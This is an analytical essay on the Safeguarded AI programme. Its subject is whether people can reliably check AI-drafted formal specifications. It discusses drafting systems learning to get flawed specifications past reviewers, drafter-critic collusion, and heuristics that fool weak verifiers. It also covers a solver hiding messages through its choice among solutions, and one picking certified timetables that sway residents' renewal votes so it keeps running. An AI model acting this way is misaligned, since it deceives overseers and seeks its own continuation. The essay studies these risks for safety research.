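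Participants preferred specifications with the symbols translated into English, but the translation made no significant difference to their accuracy. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods were highly confident both when they were right and when they were wrong, so an approver's confidence is weak evidence that a draft is sound.

The participants were new to the task and could earn at most $50. People who had worked with a railway's specifications for years might do better. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues tested people with more relevant training. The researchers began the project after two of them attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic and the audience did not notice.

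The main written surveys covered 57 students on an applied logic course and 29 researchers who had used the logic before. Most questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The students mistranslated 23% of formulas into English, and the researchers 15%. When translating from English into formulas, the students got 47% wrong and the researchers 28%. A missing "always" was the most common mistake. In a later round, 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud did about as well as the first group.

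These results give some support to having AI write the formulas and people read them, since people read formulas more accurately than they write them. But if errors are independent, a researcher who misreads 15% of short formulas would read ten correctly only about 20% of the time.

Experts also approve specifications that a trivial result would satisfy. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists share. It required that everything in the result appear in both lists and that nothing appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty result always meets both conditions because nothing requires the shared elements to be included. Automated tests exposed this gap. Across the whole evaluation, they found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent.

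High ratings from trained readers therefore need careful interpretation. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated specifications for 14 functions without knowing which system had written them, and they rated those from the paper's own AI tool highly. The ratings show that the specifications looked right to people trained in the language, as the specification in Lahiri's example did to experts.

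### How often do AI systems write flawed specifications?

The assumption that 5% of drafts are flawed may be optimistic as well. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three language models a written requirement and a C program that was supposed to meet it, and asked them to write a formal specification for checking the program. In 903 cases the program was wrong, but nobody told the models. A specification that captured the requirement should have exposed the fault by causing verification to fail.

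Each model produced a specification that was both valid in form and classified as faithful for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, and the automated checks could not classify many of the more complicated specifications from GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three.

Most of the bad specifications would not have certified a faulty program, because they were invalid or failed verification for some other reason. But across the three models, 185 of the 1,730 valid specifications, or about 11%, did certify one. The researchers classified 74 of these as too weak to exclude the fault and 111 as misled, meaning that the specification followed the program's behaviour instead of the requirement. GPT-5.5 produced fewer of these, 33 out of 727, but 27 of the 33 were misled.

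A railway could have the same problem. If a drafting system receives a resident's noise complaint together with the current timetable, it may write a specification that the timetable already satisfies. A resident who approved that specification would be approving the noise they had complained about.

Wang and colleagues also let the models revise their specifications using feedback from the verifier and an AI judge. This raised the share of faithful specifications for faulty programs from 25% to 29%. But GPT-5.5 did best after one round of repairs and then got worse. The researchers warn that further repair may move a specification towards the faulty code.

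Even specifications that researchers publish for others to use contain many errors. One example is the vericoding benchmark, a set of 12,504 specifications that ARIA cites. According to Amster and colleagues, its creators checked specifications themselves and found that roughly 10% were too weak and about another 17% were poor translations of the original task.

### What happens when a model learns from its reviewers

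Nobody in these experiments had trained a system to get bad specifications past the people judging them. The assumption that 80% of fitted drafts get past reviewers is therefore only an illustration, but there is evidence that training on approval makes this more likely. OpenAI's 2019 summariser learned to copy sentences because hurried labelers liked copying. In 2024, researchers found that training language models on human feedback made them better at convincing evaluators, even when their answers were wrong.

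An AI system's explanation can hide a flaw even without any such training, as a 2026 experiment by Amster and colleagues shows. One model translated formulas into English, and another compared the translations with the original requirements. The second model caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the flawed formulas when the translating model had read the requirement first, probably because the translations had started to echo the requirement.

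This matters for approvers because the AI system that explains a draft will often be the one that wrote it. It has the resident's wish in its conversation, so its explanation may describe the wish more faithfully than it describes the formula. The reader here was another AI model, and a person who hopes to find the wish in the explanation might be even easier to mislead.

### Small changes under review

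The version control in the earlier Safeguarded AI plans would let reviewers judge one small change at a time, which makes it harder to hide a flaw in a long document. As Kolly and Segerie describe it, the system would also store disapprovals and log the discussion.

Short formulas are still hard to judge. The specifications in the capture-the-flag experiment had 17 to 49 symbols, and within that range the shorter ones were not significantly easier to judge.

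Two changes can also be harmless separately and harmful together. In the microphone example, one change limits the rule to windows with working microphones, and another adds a battery-saving schedule to the world model. Different people might approve them months apart. davidad's 2022 plan offers some protection because it requires updating preferences when the part of the world model they depend on changes. But whoever reviews that update still has to notice that the rule no longer covers any windows.

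A stored history of drafts helps against resubmission, because a reviewer who can see that a draft has failed nine times has a reason to look harder. Ammann, in a 2026 thesis, calls for infrastructure that preserves dead ends as well as successful paths. But a drafting system could also use a record of what each person accepted and rejected to learn their habits. It would be safer to show the record to reviewers and keep it out of the drafting system's training data.

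Requiring a second approval is another simple defence. If two reviewers each miss 10% of flawed drafts and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%, and the chance that at least one of ten flawed drafts is approved falls from 65% to about 10%. The second reviewer adds little if both overlook the same things, as reviewers with the same training may well do.

### Separate AI critics

An AI critic can read every draft without getting tired. Amster and colleagues' tool uses two models: one translates the formula into English without access to the requirement, and the other compares this translation with the requirement without access to the formula. In one example, the comparison exposed a mistake because the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the translation described removing the last one.

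On the small program contracts, the tool caught 94.5% of the flawed ones and wrongly disputed about 8% of the good ones, compared with 20% for a single model that read both texts at once. The benefit of splitting the work varied. On mathematical statements in the language Lean, the tool caught 88% of the flawed ones, while a single model with similar hints caught 96%. The tool still did better overall because it raised fewer false alarms, but for a safety specification a missed flaw is usually the worse error. With a stronger model as judge, a version of the tool did hardly better than that model working alone.

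A critic this good would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the reviewers' mistakes. In the earlier calculation, reviewers approved 40 of the 50 flawed drafts when the system had tailored its drafts to them. A critic that caught 94.5% of flawed drafts would miss about 2 of those 40.

That is probably too hopeful. The flaws in this test were simple edits to short texts, such as a changed number or a reversed statement, and none was designed to fool a critic. Also, if developers reward a drafting system only when both the critic and the reviewer accept its work, the system will learn to satisfy both.

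davidad thought that careful design could make it very unlikely for AI systems to collude, but he believed this would take large groups of them. In an unconstrained game between just two, he expected collusion to become almost certain as they became superintelligent. A drafter and a critic may also fail together without colluding. If both run on the same commercial model, as the 2026 plan allows, a misunderstanding in one is likely to occur in the other.

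### Showing people outcomes instead of formulas

davidad's fault-finding elicitors would show people appalling outcomes that a draft allows. For the microphone rule, this could be a night of 90-decibel trains during which the limit holds perfectly. The resident needs no logic to object to that.

There is good evidence that concrete cases help. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which result is right. If the task is to find the elements two lists share, the tool might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers no, the result should not repeat elements. In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with the tool and 40% without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the difference is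 large. Siu and colleagues also recommend showing people example runs. They further recommend asking people to choose between several specifications instead of approving or rejecting one, which might reduce the bias towards saying yes.

The automated tests that exposed the empty-list problem need even less human input. Each test replaces a known right answer with a wrong one and checks that the specification rejects it. For example, the shared elements of [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] are [2, 3], so a specification that also accepts an empty list is too weak. For the railway, an engineer could add a 90-decibel train at 3 a.m. to a recording of an acceptable night and check whether the formula still holds.

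Such tests don't require a model of what people approve of, and a persuasive explanation cannot change their results. But somebody has to choose which wrong outcomes to try, and an engineer who thinks only of noise will not test for vibration.

Elicitors could find harms that nobody had thought to test for, but only if they can predict what people would object to. A drafting system could use the same predictions to avoid raising objections. An elicitor can also steer a review through its choice of cases, even if everything it says is true. For example, it could show a resident twenty scenarios about noise and none about vibration.

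The auditing tools in Ammann's thesis have the same weakness, because they also select what people see. Her plan would let people trace particular choices to their source, which would help an auditor who suspected biased selection. Programmes could also use elicitors from several independent developers and add scenarios that an ordinary program picks at random. Most of the random scenarios would be uneventful, but none would have been chosen to reassure the people approving the specification.

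### Dalrymple's answer

Dalrymple has replied to the objection that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors. In his design, people audit formal specifications instead of judging how good a plan's consequences look. They give feedback on simulated consequences only to identify forgotten safety properties. He argues that the policy is not optimised for this feedback, so the standard mechanism that produces misleading outputs is absent. He also expects requirements to be much simpler than the plans that meet them, so that people can check the requirements even if nobody can follow the plan.

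This is a strong answer about the solver. A timetable doesn't score higher for appealing to the resident if the resident's reaction isn't part of the solver's scoring.

It is much weaker for the system that drafts the specification, since a draft succeeds only if people accept it. If developers train that system on accepted drafts, human approval becomes an optimisation target again, one step earlier in the process. Even if they don't, the commercial models that the 2026 plan relies on have often already been trained on human ratings.

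A commenter raised the related danger that AI-powered persuasion could leave everybody effectively insane, and doubted that anyone could specify this catastrophe without first settling what people value or what counts as a sound argument. Dalrymple replied that his design lets a superintelligence argue only that a proposed policy satisfies the specification in the world model. Arguments about what people should want all happen earlier, while people draft the specification with AI assistants no smarter than humans.

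So his defence of the drafting stage depends on the human-level cap, which the 2026 thesis doesn't include. Even with the cap, the experiments give little reason for confidence, because no person or AI was trying to persuade the participants who misjudged the capture-the-flag specifications.

### Are the approvers in the world model?

In Dalrymple's design, the world model should make few assumptions about how people behave. It might include both yes and no as possible answers from an approver, but it would not predict which answer a particular message would produce. The solver would then have no way to calculate how to win a vote.

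He combines this with a penalty for making the world diverge from what would have happened without powerful AI. In the model, residents can react in any way to messages they are sent, so the verifier has to consider the most disruptive reaction. The penalty for a policy that includes sending messages may therefore be large, while a policy that leaves residents alone avoids this.

The same commenter asked how the penalty would permit ordinary side effects but rule out propaganda. A new night train, for example, changes when people go out, where they work and how well they sleep. Unless someone defines divergence precisely, a penalty strict enough to rule out propaganda might rule out the train too.

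Dalrymple acknowledges that someone could misuse the system and defeat the protection by replacing the agnostic model with a detailed one of how human nervous systems respond to language. The solver would still submit only proofs, but the policy it found would probably use persuasion once deployed. Reviewers should therefore be wary of changes that make the model of people more accurate. A formula that predicts which announcements make passengers move along the platform is useful, but it also gives the solver its first information about which words influence people.

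Leaving approvers out of the model also has a drawback, because the verifier cannot check effects on something the model doesn't represent. Suppose residents must reapprove a railway's controller every year, and the controller also writes the notices that tell them how noisy the trains have been. Those notices may gradually make residents less inclined to object. The verifier can correctly certify every year that the trains stay within the noise limit, while the residents' approval becomes less independent of the controller.

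Dalrymple's proposed time limit removes one incentive to sway people. The policy gets no credit for anything that happens after its period ends, so it gains nothing from persuading people to renew it. The notices could still influence people by accident, for example if the controller words them to reduce complaints during the current year.

Engineers could add a model of how notices affect residents' judgement, but that would give the solver the information the design tries to withhold. A simpler option is a specification that forbids the controller from sending free text to anyone who votes on its renewal, with a separate program reporting the measurements in a fixed format. A verifier can check such a rule without any theory of persuasion.

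The drafting system can't work under that rule, because its job is to talk with the people who approve its drafts. Those conversations happen before there is an agreed specification to check anything against, and the certificate for the finished railway does not cover them.

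## What does it cost to confine preferences to the specification?

People have to finish a specification before a solver can use it. For a railway, this requirement means long meetings about noise, crowding and cost, but it may prevent the method from doing most of the job in teaching or nursing.

Critics have raised this cost and several others. Kolly and Segerie listed many of them in their 2023 post explaining davidad's plan, and called the plan crazy but better than having no strategy. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats are not achievable in the near term. The fullest reply is Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), which she wrote before taking over ARIA's programme. She defends the modest claim that the approach deserves serious investment, and she concedes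 some points to the critics.

### Work that consists of dealing with people

Suppose an AI tutor helps a pupil with fractions. A verifier could easily check a limit on the length of lessons, but the parents want the pupil to understand fractions. They can put that in the specification, where the design places preferences, as "at least 80% on next month's test". But the world model would then have to describe how this pupil reacts to an explanation, what bores them and where they will go wrong next. The solver would search that description for whatever raises the score.

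A cautious world model allows for any human reaction, so it doesn't have to describe the person. In a negotiation, that leaves very little to certify. Suppose an AI system is buying a house for someone, and the model lets the seller accept or refuse any offer. The verifier can confirm that the system will never pay more than £200,000, which is useful. But it can't confirm that the system will get the house, because the seller may refuse every offer.

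Ammann accepts much of this. She thinks the approach works best in fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers smooths out the differences. She doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally.

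The law of large numbers lets grid operators predict total demand more accurately than any one household's demand. If each of a million households independently has a 10% chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute, about 100,000 kettles will be on, and the total will almost always be within 1% of that. For a single household, the operator can say only that the kettle is probably off. Averaging also fails when people stop acting independently, as they do at half-time in a big football match, but operators can check in advance when matches are scheduled.

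Dickson thinks the awkward cases include nearly everything that matters, because the worst AI threats all involve people at some point. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't misinform anyone, a developer would need to know whether the user will post it online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, and then model its readers' minds. Misinformation is also hard to define, since a genuine photograph can badly mislead people when someone shows it out of context. A commenter under Kolly and Segerie's post thought guarantees about computers already looked very hard, but called them "easy mode" compared with proving that an AI system won't persuade people in ways they would have rejected beforehand.

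Ammann says the approach is meant for AI systems that may be too dangerous to talk to directly, partly because they could exploit human psychology. She proposes narrowing what such a system can transmit. Suppose 1,024 timetables satisfy a specification. A solver could in principle send a hidden 10-bit message by choosing among them, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If a proof shows that only one solution exists, the solver can only return it or decline, and that choice conveys one bit.

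Under Ammann's post, one commenter asked how anyone could write a cautious but true model of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that fewer than N bits cannot harm anyone, and stopping after N answers. Nobody knows a good value for N, and the same commenter noted that the time or energy an answer takes could leak more information.

Limiting the AI's output this way might work for a timetable, but an AI tutor that sends one bit per answer can only mark the pupil right or wrong, and can't explain why. The protection works by preventing conversation, which is most of the service in teaching, care and negotiation. The person who asked about psychology also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used powerful AI only where they could verify that a solution is sound and unique. Ammann's post doesn't give an estimate.

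### What caution gives up

Guarantees can take a lot of computation even when they don't require modelling a mind. Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole human body, roughly 36 trillion cells, for years of simulated time. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell.

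Ammann replies that a guarantee doesn't need this precision, so nobody has to predict how often a patient will cough. It would be enough to compare every protein that the virus's genes encode with every protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in.

She is right that this question is much easier, and it is a good example of how a model can be true without being exact. But as she acknowledges, her test would reject some helpful gene therapies. To allow some of them, she would build up a store of antibodies against the suspicious proteins and refuse to make only those sequences for which no antibody works. She doesn't claim that anyone can do this yet.

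Omohundro, replying under her post, described a simpler rule, under which the same machine would make only sequences on a list that a biosafety board had approved. A verifier can check that rule easily because the board has already done the difficult thinking, but a researcher with a harmless new sequence has to wait for the board to approve it.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, doubts that cautious models of the world can be both true and informative. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that using a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. He also expects machine learning to keep beating explicit, verified software at the tasks machine learning does best. In a comment on Ammann's post, he called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought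 this was unfair to a field whose main position paper was less than a year old.

A reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post raised the most concrete challenge, asking how the plan would handle a superhumanly efficient, AI-designed factory that makes robots. The reviewer found it quite implausible that anyone could build and run such a factory with a proof of safety, yet thought that doing so was about the least AI would have to do to be useful. The reviewer also asked whether robots that do household chores were out of scope.

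Few people need to enter a robot factory, and a fence can keep out the rest, so modelling workers' minds is not the main obstacle to proving it safe. The reviewer's doubts are about the size of the simulation, the difficulty of the proofs and whether anyone would accept the expense. Human behaviour becomes a problem once the robots leave the factory, because a safety proof would then have to cover what buyers do with them or else apply only inside the factory.

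davidad has a partial answer to the general worry about lost performance, which is that he expected it. He thought the most likely way for his approach to fail was paralysis, with the AI system doing nothing, though he believed that some ambitious and valuable tasks could avoid this. The robot that froze in the cafeteria crowd failed in the same way.

### The experts' time

davidad's plan would turn a large part of human knowledge into formulas that people check line by line. Kolly and Segerie mention two million scientific papers to go through, only a handful of which would contain crucial information. davidad agreed that this would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects but thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. The reviewer who doubted the robot factory found that very implausible too.

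The world model is supposed to start at the level of quantum chemistry. A commenter who had simulated quantum chemistry for years wrote that simulating a cube one nanometre wide can occupy hundreds of processor cores for days. Another commenter with relevant experience guessed that the whole simulation would take 60 years to develop, not six.

Qualified reviewers are also scarce. To handle uncertainty, the plan relies on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason with sets of probability distributions and prepare for the worst one. Kolly and Segerie report that Vanessa Kosoy, one of its developers, thought only three people fully understood the series of articles that explains it. If so, almost nobody could in practice inspect a world model written in this form, even though it would be open to inspection in principle. Kolly and Segerie saw some hope in software that lets people use advanced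 mathematics without mastering it.

Ammann expects AI to do much of the modelling, with assistants helping people in much the same way that coding assistants already help programmers. At the time, she could point to a benchmark of formal mathematics on which AI systems had gone from solving 26% of problems to 63% in a year. She would not automate the modelling completely, because people would then inherit any mistakes or hidden aims in the AI system that did it.

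Dickson agrees that AI will help with proofs, but argues that the hardest work comes earlier, in modelling and specification, where experts have already spent millions of hours. He expected major help there only from superintelligent AI, which would be too late. He was too pessimistic about how soon AI would be useful for formal work on software, but his distinction between proof work and modelling and specification holds up well where people are involved. For example, faster proof search would not have reduced the time HASH's team spent interviewing more than 80 people about pharmaceutical supply chains.

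Kolly and Segerie also worry that so many parts of the plan have to work together. They discuss four main hypotheses: that a good enough world model is possible, that a short list of safety conditions would suffice, that machines can check policies against them, and that training can produce AI systems that stop on time. If these were independent and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be about 32%. In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, davidad gave the plan about a 30% chance of working in time.

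### Wishes that nobody wrote down

Suppose a care home uses a certified scheduler for its night staff. The specification requires that every resident receive their medicine within 15 minutes of the right time and that nobody who rings wait longer than five minutes. The solver meets both limits with one nurse fewer, and one resident loses the ten minutes a nurse used to spend sitting with her after her tablets. The specification didn't cover those visits because she had never mentioned them to anyone, having never had to do without them.

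A good elicitor might have asked the resident about it, and an AI system with a detailed model of her might have predicted that she would mind. The solver could do neither because it had only the formulas.

*Safety First*, a post about davidad's plan, gives the standard defence, which is to exclude actively harmful outcomes first and work out the rest later. Ammann similarly separates safety from performance. In a reach-avoid problem, a controller has to reach a goal while staying out of forbidden states. For the care home, the goal would be medicine on time and the forbidden states might include a fall that nobody attends to, but neither would cover giving a resident ten minutes of company.

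Ammann adds that almost every approach to AI safety has a gap between what people mean and what they manage to specify. At least everyone can read a formal specification. If a developer trains a chatbot on a written list of principles, nobody can say exactly how the list affects its behaviour.

That comparison is fair for a rule that people want enforced. It is less convincing for company at the bedside, because a model trained on human writing has learned a good deal about loneliness that nobody had to list. The defence works best when the AI system does only part of the job. If nurses can depart from the rota when they see reason to, they can supply much of what the specification left out, but then the certificate no longer describes what happens on the ward.

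### Changing the specification

Once a resident's family complains, the care home can add a requirement for companionship to the specification. Someone then has to formalise it, others have to review it, and the solver has to find a new rota and a new proof before people approve the result. By contrast, the Minecraft assistant that learned from its player removed the other blocks after seeing only one removed.

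Short deployments are the main remedy. In the version of the plan that Kolly and Segerie describe, the top-level policy might run for a week at a time, and the narrower policies beneath it for a minute. If the top-level policy turns out badly, people can delete it and repeat the earlier stages. Ammann notes that a shorter period is easier to verify but leaves less time to verify the next policy.

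Better tools should speed up the mechanical part. In a 2026 thesis, Ammann calls for a database that rechecks only what is affected by a change, such as a new fact. But if the committee that approves changes meets once a month, a new wish will wait about two weeks on average before the committee considers it, even if drafting and proof together take only an hour.

The committee could meet every day, but its members would probably read less carefully, and people already misjudge formal specifications when they have time to study them. Some delay is also useful because it gives a family time to reconsider a request made in anger and makes it harder for anyone to push through a change while the approvers are under pressure. A two-week delay matters little to a grid operator, whose customers' preferences shift over years, but a nurse's discretion would help a resident who is frightened tonight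 more than any revision procedure could.

### Agreeing on one text

A specification for a care home has to satisfy perhaps a hundred people, whereas davidad's plan needed one that powerful countries and companies would accept. Kolly and Segerie asked who would take part, how much weight each party would have, and how anyone would evaluate each party's gains and losses in every scenario. They also thought the major AI companies would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year while others built the simulation.

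davidad was more hopeful. Different companies seemed best at different parts of it, so he thought a shared programme like the International Space Station would suit it better than a single secret project. Early versions might even help governments and companies decide how to divide research money. He wanted formal commitments from AI companies by 2028 at the latest and an international consortium by 2029.

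Dalrymple's 2024 thesis suggests that parties could agree to use guaranteed-safe AI if it captured more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. Whether that is plausible depends on how dangerous they think unconstrained AI is. Suppose a country's wealth is 100 and a catastrophe would reduce it to zero. If unconstrained AI would add 10, a guaranteed-safe version that captures 5% of this adds 0.5. The country expects to be wealthier with the guaranteed-safe version if it thinks the chance of catastrophe from unconstrained AI is above 8.6%, since 110 × (1 − 0.086) is about 100.5. If unconstrained AI would double the country's wealth, the threshold rises to 47.5%, so parties that expect larger gains from AI must also think a catastrophe is more likely before they would accept 5% of those gains.

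That calculation also assumes that the country's choice alone determines the outcome. If a rival continues without guarantees, the country still faces much of the danger and gets 0.5 instead of 10. One reader of the thesis doubted that 5% would tempt anyone and expected the plan to need worldwide enforcement.

Parties that agree on a specification also have to trust that it applies to the machine in use. Dickson asks how anyone would know that this machine is the one described in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or faulty part. He thinks this would take continuous inspections that AI companies would be unlikely to accept. Ammann would use cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware to tie each certificate to a particular system. A company could prove that it had respected a limit without revealing anything else about its system. This problem seems easier to solve than reaching the agreement,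 because it doesn't require the parties to want the same thing.

One of the 2023 post's two authors later reviewed the plan's progress and found that international coordination was an even bigger bottleneck than expected, though this was also true of other plans. ARIA has since given up on a timely consensus, but it funds research on law, deliberation and social choice. Ammann's 2026 thesis still lists how to combine people's preferences fairly as an open problem.

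### What ARIA tried

ARIA's 2024 criteria for choosing applications favoured well-understood, predictable domains. The first projects were in energy, driving, clinical trials, logistics and telecoms. People matter in all five, but usually as totals, such as a city's energy demand or the number of phone calls. Clinical trials depend on whether patients drop out, but planners can often work with a percentage. Driving comes closest to the difficult cases, since a single pedestrian can decide the outcome. None of the five is mainly about teaching, bedside care or negotiation.

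The 2026 thesis gives no results from the projects, so there is little to judge them by so far. Kolly and Segerie had earlier proposed a test in a video game, an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", but two years later nobody had published one. The author who reviewed the plan's progress called the lack of prototypes the biggest reason for not recommending such plans to policymakers. Someone who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy replied that neither of them could work out what the proposed game was supposed to be. ARIA later invited proposals for small prototypes of the whole workflow, with Atari games as one possible setting.

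In the ARIA interview about its turn to cybersecurity, Dalrymple said that AI was advancing quickly, so the programme had to have an effect sooner, and that information technology gives faster feedback. He also wanted tools to help people oversee AI systems doing long research tasks. ARIA did not give difficulty with modelling people as a reason for the change. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

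The programme's history is weak evidence about domains full of people. It shows where informed supporters expected the method to work, because they started with fields in which people can mostly be counted, and Ammann's account of the method's limits supports this reading. But it doesn't show that the method fails elsewhere. The criteria had steered ARIA away from the hardest cases before anyone tried them, and the change of direction cancelled a second round of physical projects that might have come closer to those cases. The failure of a certified tutor, or of a certified driver that froze in traffic, would have been much more informative.

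Ammann lists robots in human environments and healthcare triage among ARIA's possible later applications. Triage software could help decide which patient a doctor sees next without having to talk to the patient. She leaves open whether ARIA will invite another round of proposals in 2027.

### Proofs about software

ARIA turned to cybersecurity, where specifications barely mention people and verification already had a track record. Ammann notes that in a US defence research programme, verified components such as seL4, the small core of an operating system, withstood sustained red-team attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

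Such proofs used to take a lot of expert labour, and far more for larger systems. AI is starting to reduce that labour. In the 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, general-purpose models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one verification language, but only 27% in another.

A proof about software covers only the properties in its specification. For example, proving that a program never reads or writes memory it shouldn't doesn't prove that it computes the right answers.

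Even so, the models' progress gives good reason to doubt that expert labour will always make proofs too expensive. It also fits Dickson's distinction between proving and specifying, since the models in the benchmark started from finished specifications. "No memory errors" is a short specification, and practically everyone who uses a program wants it, so nobody has to survey users or negotiate between them to write it. The same requirement can serve many programs, whereas a noise limit for one railway may suit nobody living beside another.

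Dickson's example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, illustrates how much such proofs can leave out. Its engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain failures in the landing software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounted for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore have cut the failure rate from about 50% to 40%. Risks outside the software might make up an even larger share for a care home's scheduler, since flawless code can still produce a rota that leaves a resident alone after she takes her tablets.

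## Is this a return to building AI without human models?

It is only partly a return to that approach. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted capable AI systems that hold as little information about people as possible. The solver in Safeguarded AI may hold a lot of it, and the protection comes from limiting what the solver can do with it.

A claim that the solver "works on the formal model alone" could mean that it is ignorant of people, so that nothing in it represents how they think, behave or judge. It could also mean that the solver is confined, so that whatever it knows about people makes no difference to which of its answers pass. A student who has never met the examiner can't win marks by flattery because he doesn't know the examiner's tastes, but that ignorance ends once they meet. If a machine marks a multiple-choice paper, even a student who has known the examiner for years can't win marks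 by flattery, and this remains true as long as the machine does the marking.

### The solver is not ignorant

The solver in Dalrymple's 2024 design starts as a copy of a frontier model trained on human writing. *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Kumar and Garrabrant, warns against almost exactly this. They expected an AI system trained on human-made text and video to be much more likely to develop human models than one trained in a virtual world.

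The 2022 plan looks closer to keeping the planner ignorant of humans, because davidad described the formal world model as the planner's only source of information. But in the account by Kolly and Segerie, which he proofread, pretrained language models supply the planner's initial ideas, and trial and error then refines them. Language models also guide the verification, possibly through prompts in ordinary language. A planner that starts from a timetable generated by a language model therefore inherits some of what that model has learned about passengers.

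The plan took its name from Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023), which warns against confusing roles with the systems that fill them. An arbitrarily capable model could fill any of the roles, so dividing the work among them does not limit how capable each system is.

Training might remove some of this knowledge. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis suggests pruning the network to be deployed (deleting parts of it) or distilling it (training a smaller network to imitate it). Either step could remove knowledge of people that a power grid controller never needs. But he proposes them to make the network easier to verify, and a much smaller network can still keep some of what the original learned about people.

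### What the formulas reveal

Even a solver trained on no human writing would find traces of people in its task. The specification for a transit network, for example, has to reflect something about the people who will use it. Kumar and Garrabrant call such traces implicit human models, and point out that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them.

From the limit of 50 decibels between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., a solver could infer that the people nearby rest during those hours and that noise bothers them. It could learn more about people from the world model, which davidad requires to be understandable to them, so its variables are things that people find worth distinguishing, such as trains, windows and nights. One commenter on the 2019 post argued that practically any useful way of dividing up the world is implicitly human.

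However, the amount of information is small. If a noise limit could have been any of 64 equally likely levels, it reveals 6 bits. A specification with 200 such limits reveals at most 1,200 bits, about as much as 150 characters of plain text can hold. This is negligible next to what a frontier model learns in training, but it would matter more for a reasoner trained only on mathematics, which might have no other information about people.

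The subject of the information also matters. A noise limit shows what residents want, but not how to get a bad timetable past them. The review history is more sensitive, because it shows who accepted what and who defers to whom. Ammann wants each AI agent to work from its own copy of the programme's database. If the solver's copy included the review history, it would contain a small but very useful model of the approvers. Engineers can avoid this by giving the solver only the current formulas.

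### How confinement works

davidad's 2022 plan relies on very capable AI systems to supply heuristics, which are rules of thumb that guide a search. These heuristics can change how much computing the checker needs, but not whether its answer is right. The earlier example of a car passing a pedestrian shows how a heuristic can be powerful and still have no influence on what counts as proved.

With the pedestrian limited to 1.5 m/s, the car may pass only if 0.5 + v/12 + 4.5/v is at most 2 seconds, where v is its speed. Suppose engineers want a proof for every speed from 5 to 12 m/s. A program can't try infinitely many speeds, but it can calculate a time that no speed in a range exceeds. The term v/12 is largest at the top of the range and 4.5/v is largest at the bottom, so the program adds those two worst values. For the whole range, this gives

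0.5 + 12/12 + 4.5/5 = 2.4 seconds.

That is over the limit, but it doesn't show that any speed is unsafe, because no single speed produces both worst values. The program therefore splits the range and tries again on each piece, a method called branch and bound.

A simple program might cut every failed range in half. It would need seven calculations: one for the whole range, two for the halves, which also fail, and four for the quarters, which all pass. A better heuristic would cut at 7 and 10 m/s straight away. The three pieces give 1.98, 1.98 and 1.95 seconds, so three calculations complete the proof.

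The cuts can come from any source, including an untrusted AI system. A pointless cut at 5.01 m/s makes the proof take longer. If the system proposes no cuts, the checker calculates 2.4 seconds and rejects the proof. The checker also confirms that the pieces cover the whole range. No choice of cuts can get an unsafe speed accepted, so it doesn't matter how much the system that chose them knows about the engineers.

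Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify neural networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017, and that branch and bound had raised the limit to about a million by 2022.

### Where confinement leaks

This protection depends on the type of verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, methods that would cover every case if they ran forever are at levels 6 and 7, and a method that gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure is at level 9. When Dalrymple revised his thesis, he widened the machine-learning work to include levels 7 to 9, so a sound limit was no longer essential.

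With the weaker methods, a heuristic can change the risk estimate as well as the speed. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely scenarios, a controller injures someone in 20 of them, and the verifier has time to examine 5,000. If it picks them at random, the chance that it misses all 20 is about one in a million. If a heuristic makes it skip those 20, it finds no injuries and estimates the risk at zero. More time would correct the estimate, but people may deploy the controller first. A sound method would report that the risk could still be as high as 50%, because half the scenarios remain unexamined.

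When several policies pass a sound checker, the solver can still choose among them. Suppose one in 100 acceptable timetables puts the quietest nights just before residents vote on whether to renew the system. Choosing at random from the acceptable timetables would produce one of these 1% of the time. A solver that could predict how the timetable would affect the vote, and aimed to be renewed, could submit one every time with a valid certificate.

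Dalrymple's answer to such worries was that the solver cannot calculate how to win a vote, because the world model does not predict how approvers will respond. This works if the solver has no other information about how they will respond. A frontier model can make its own predictions, but it would still need a reason to use them, since the specification does not reward winning votes.

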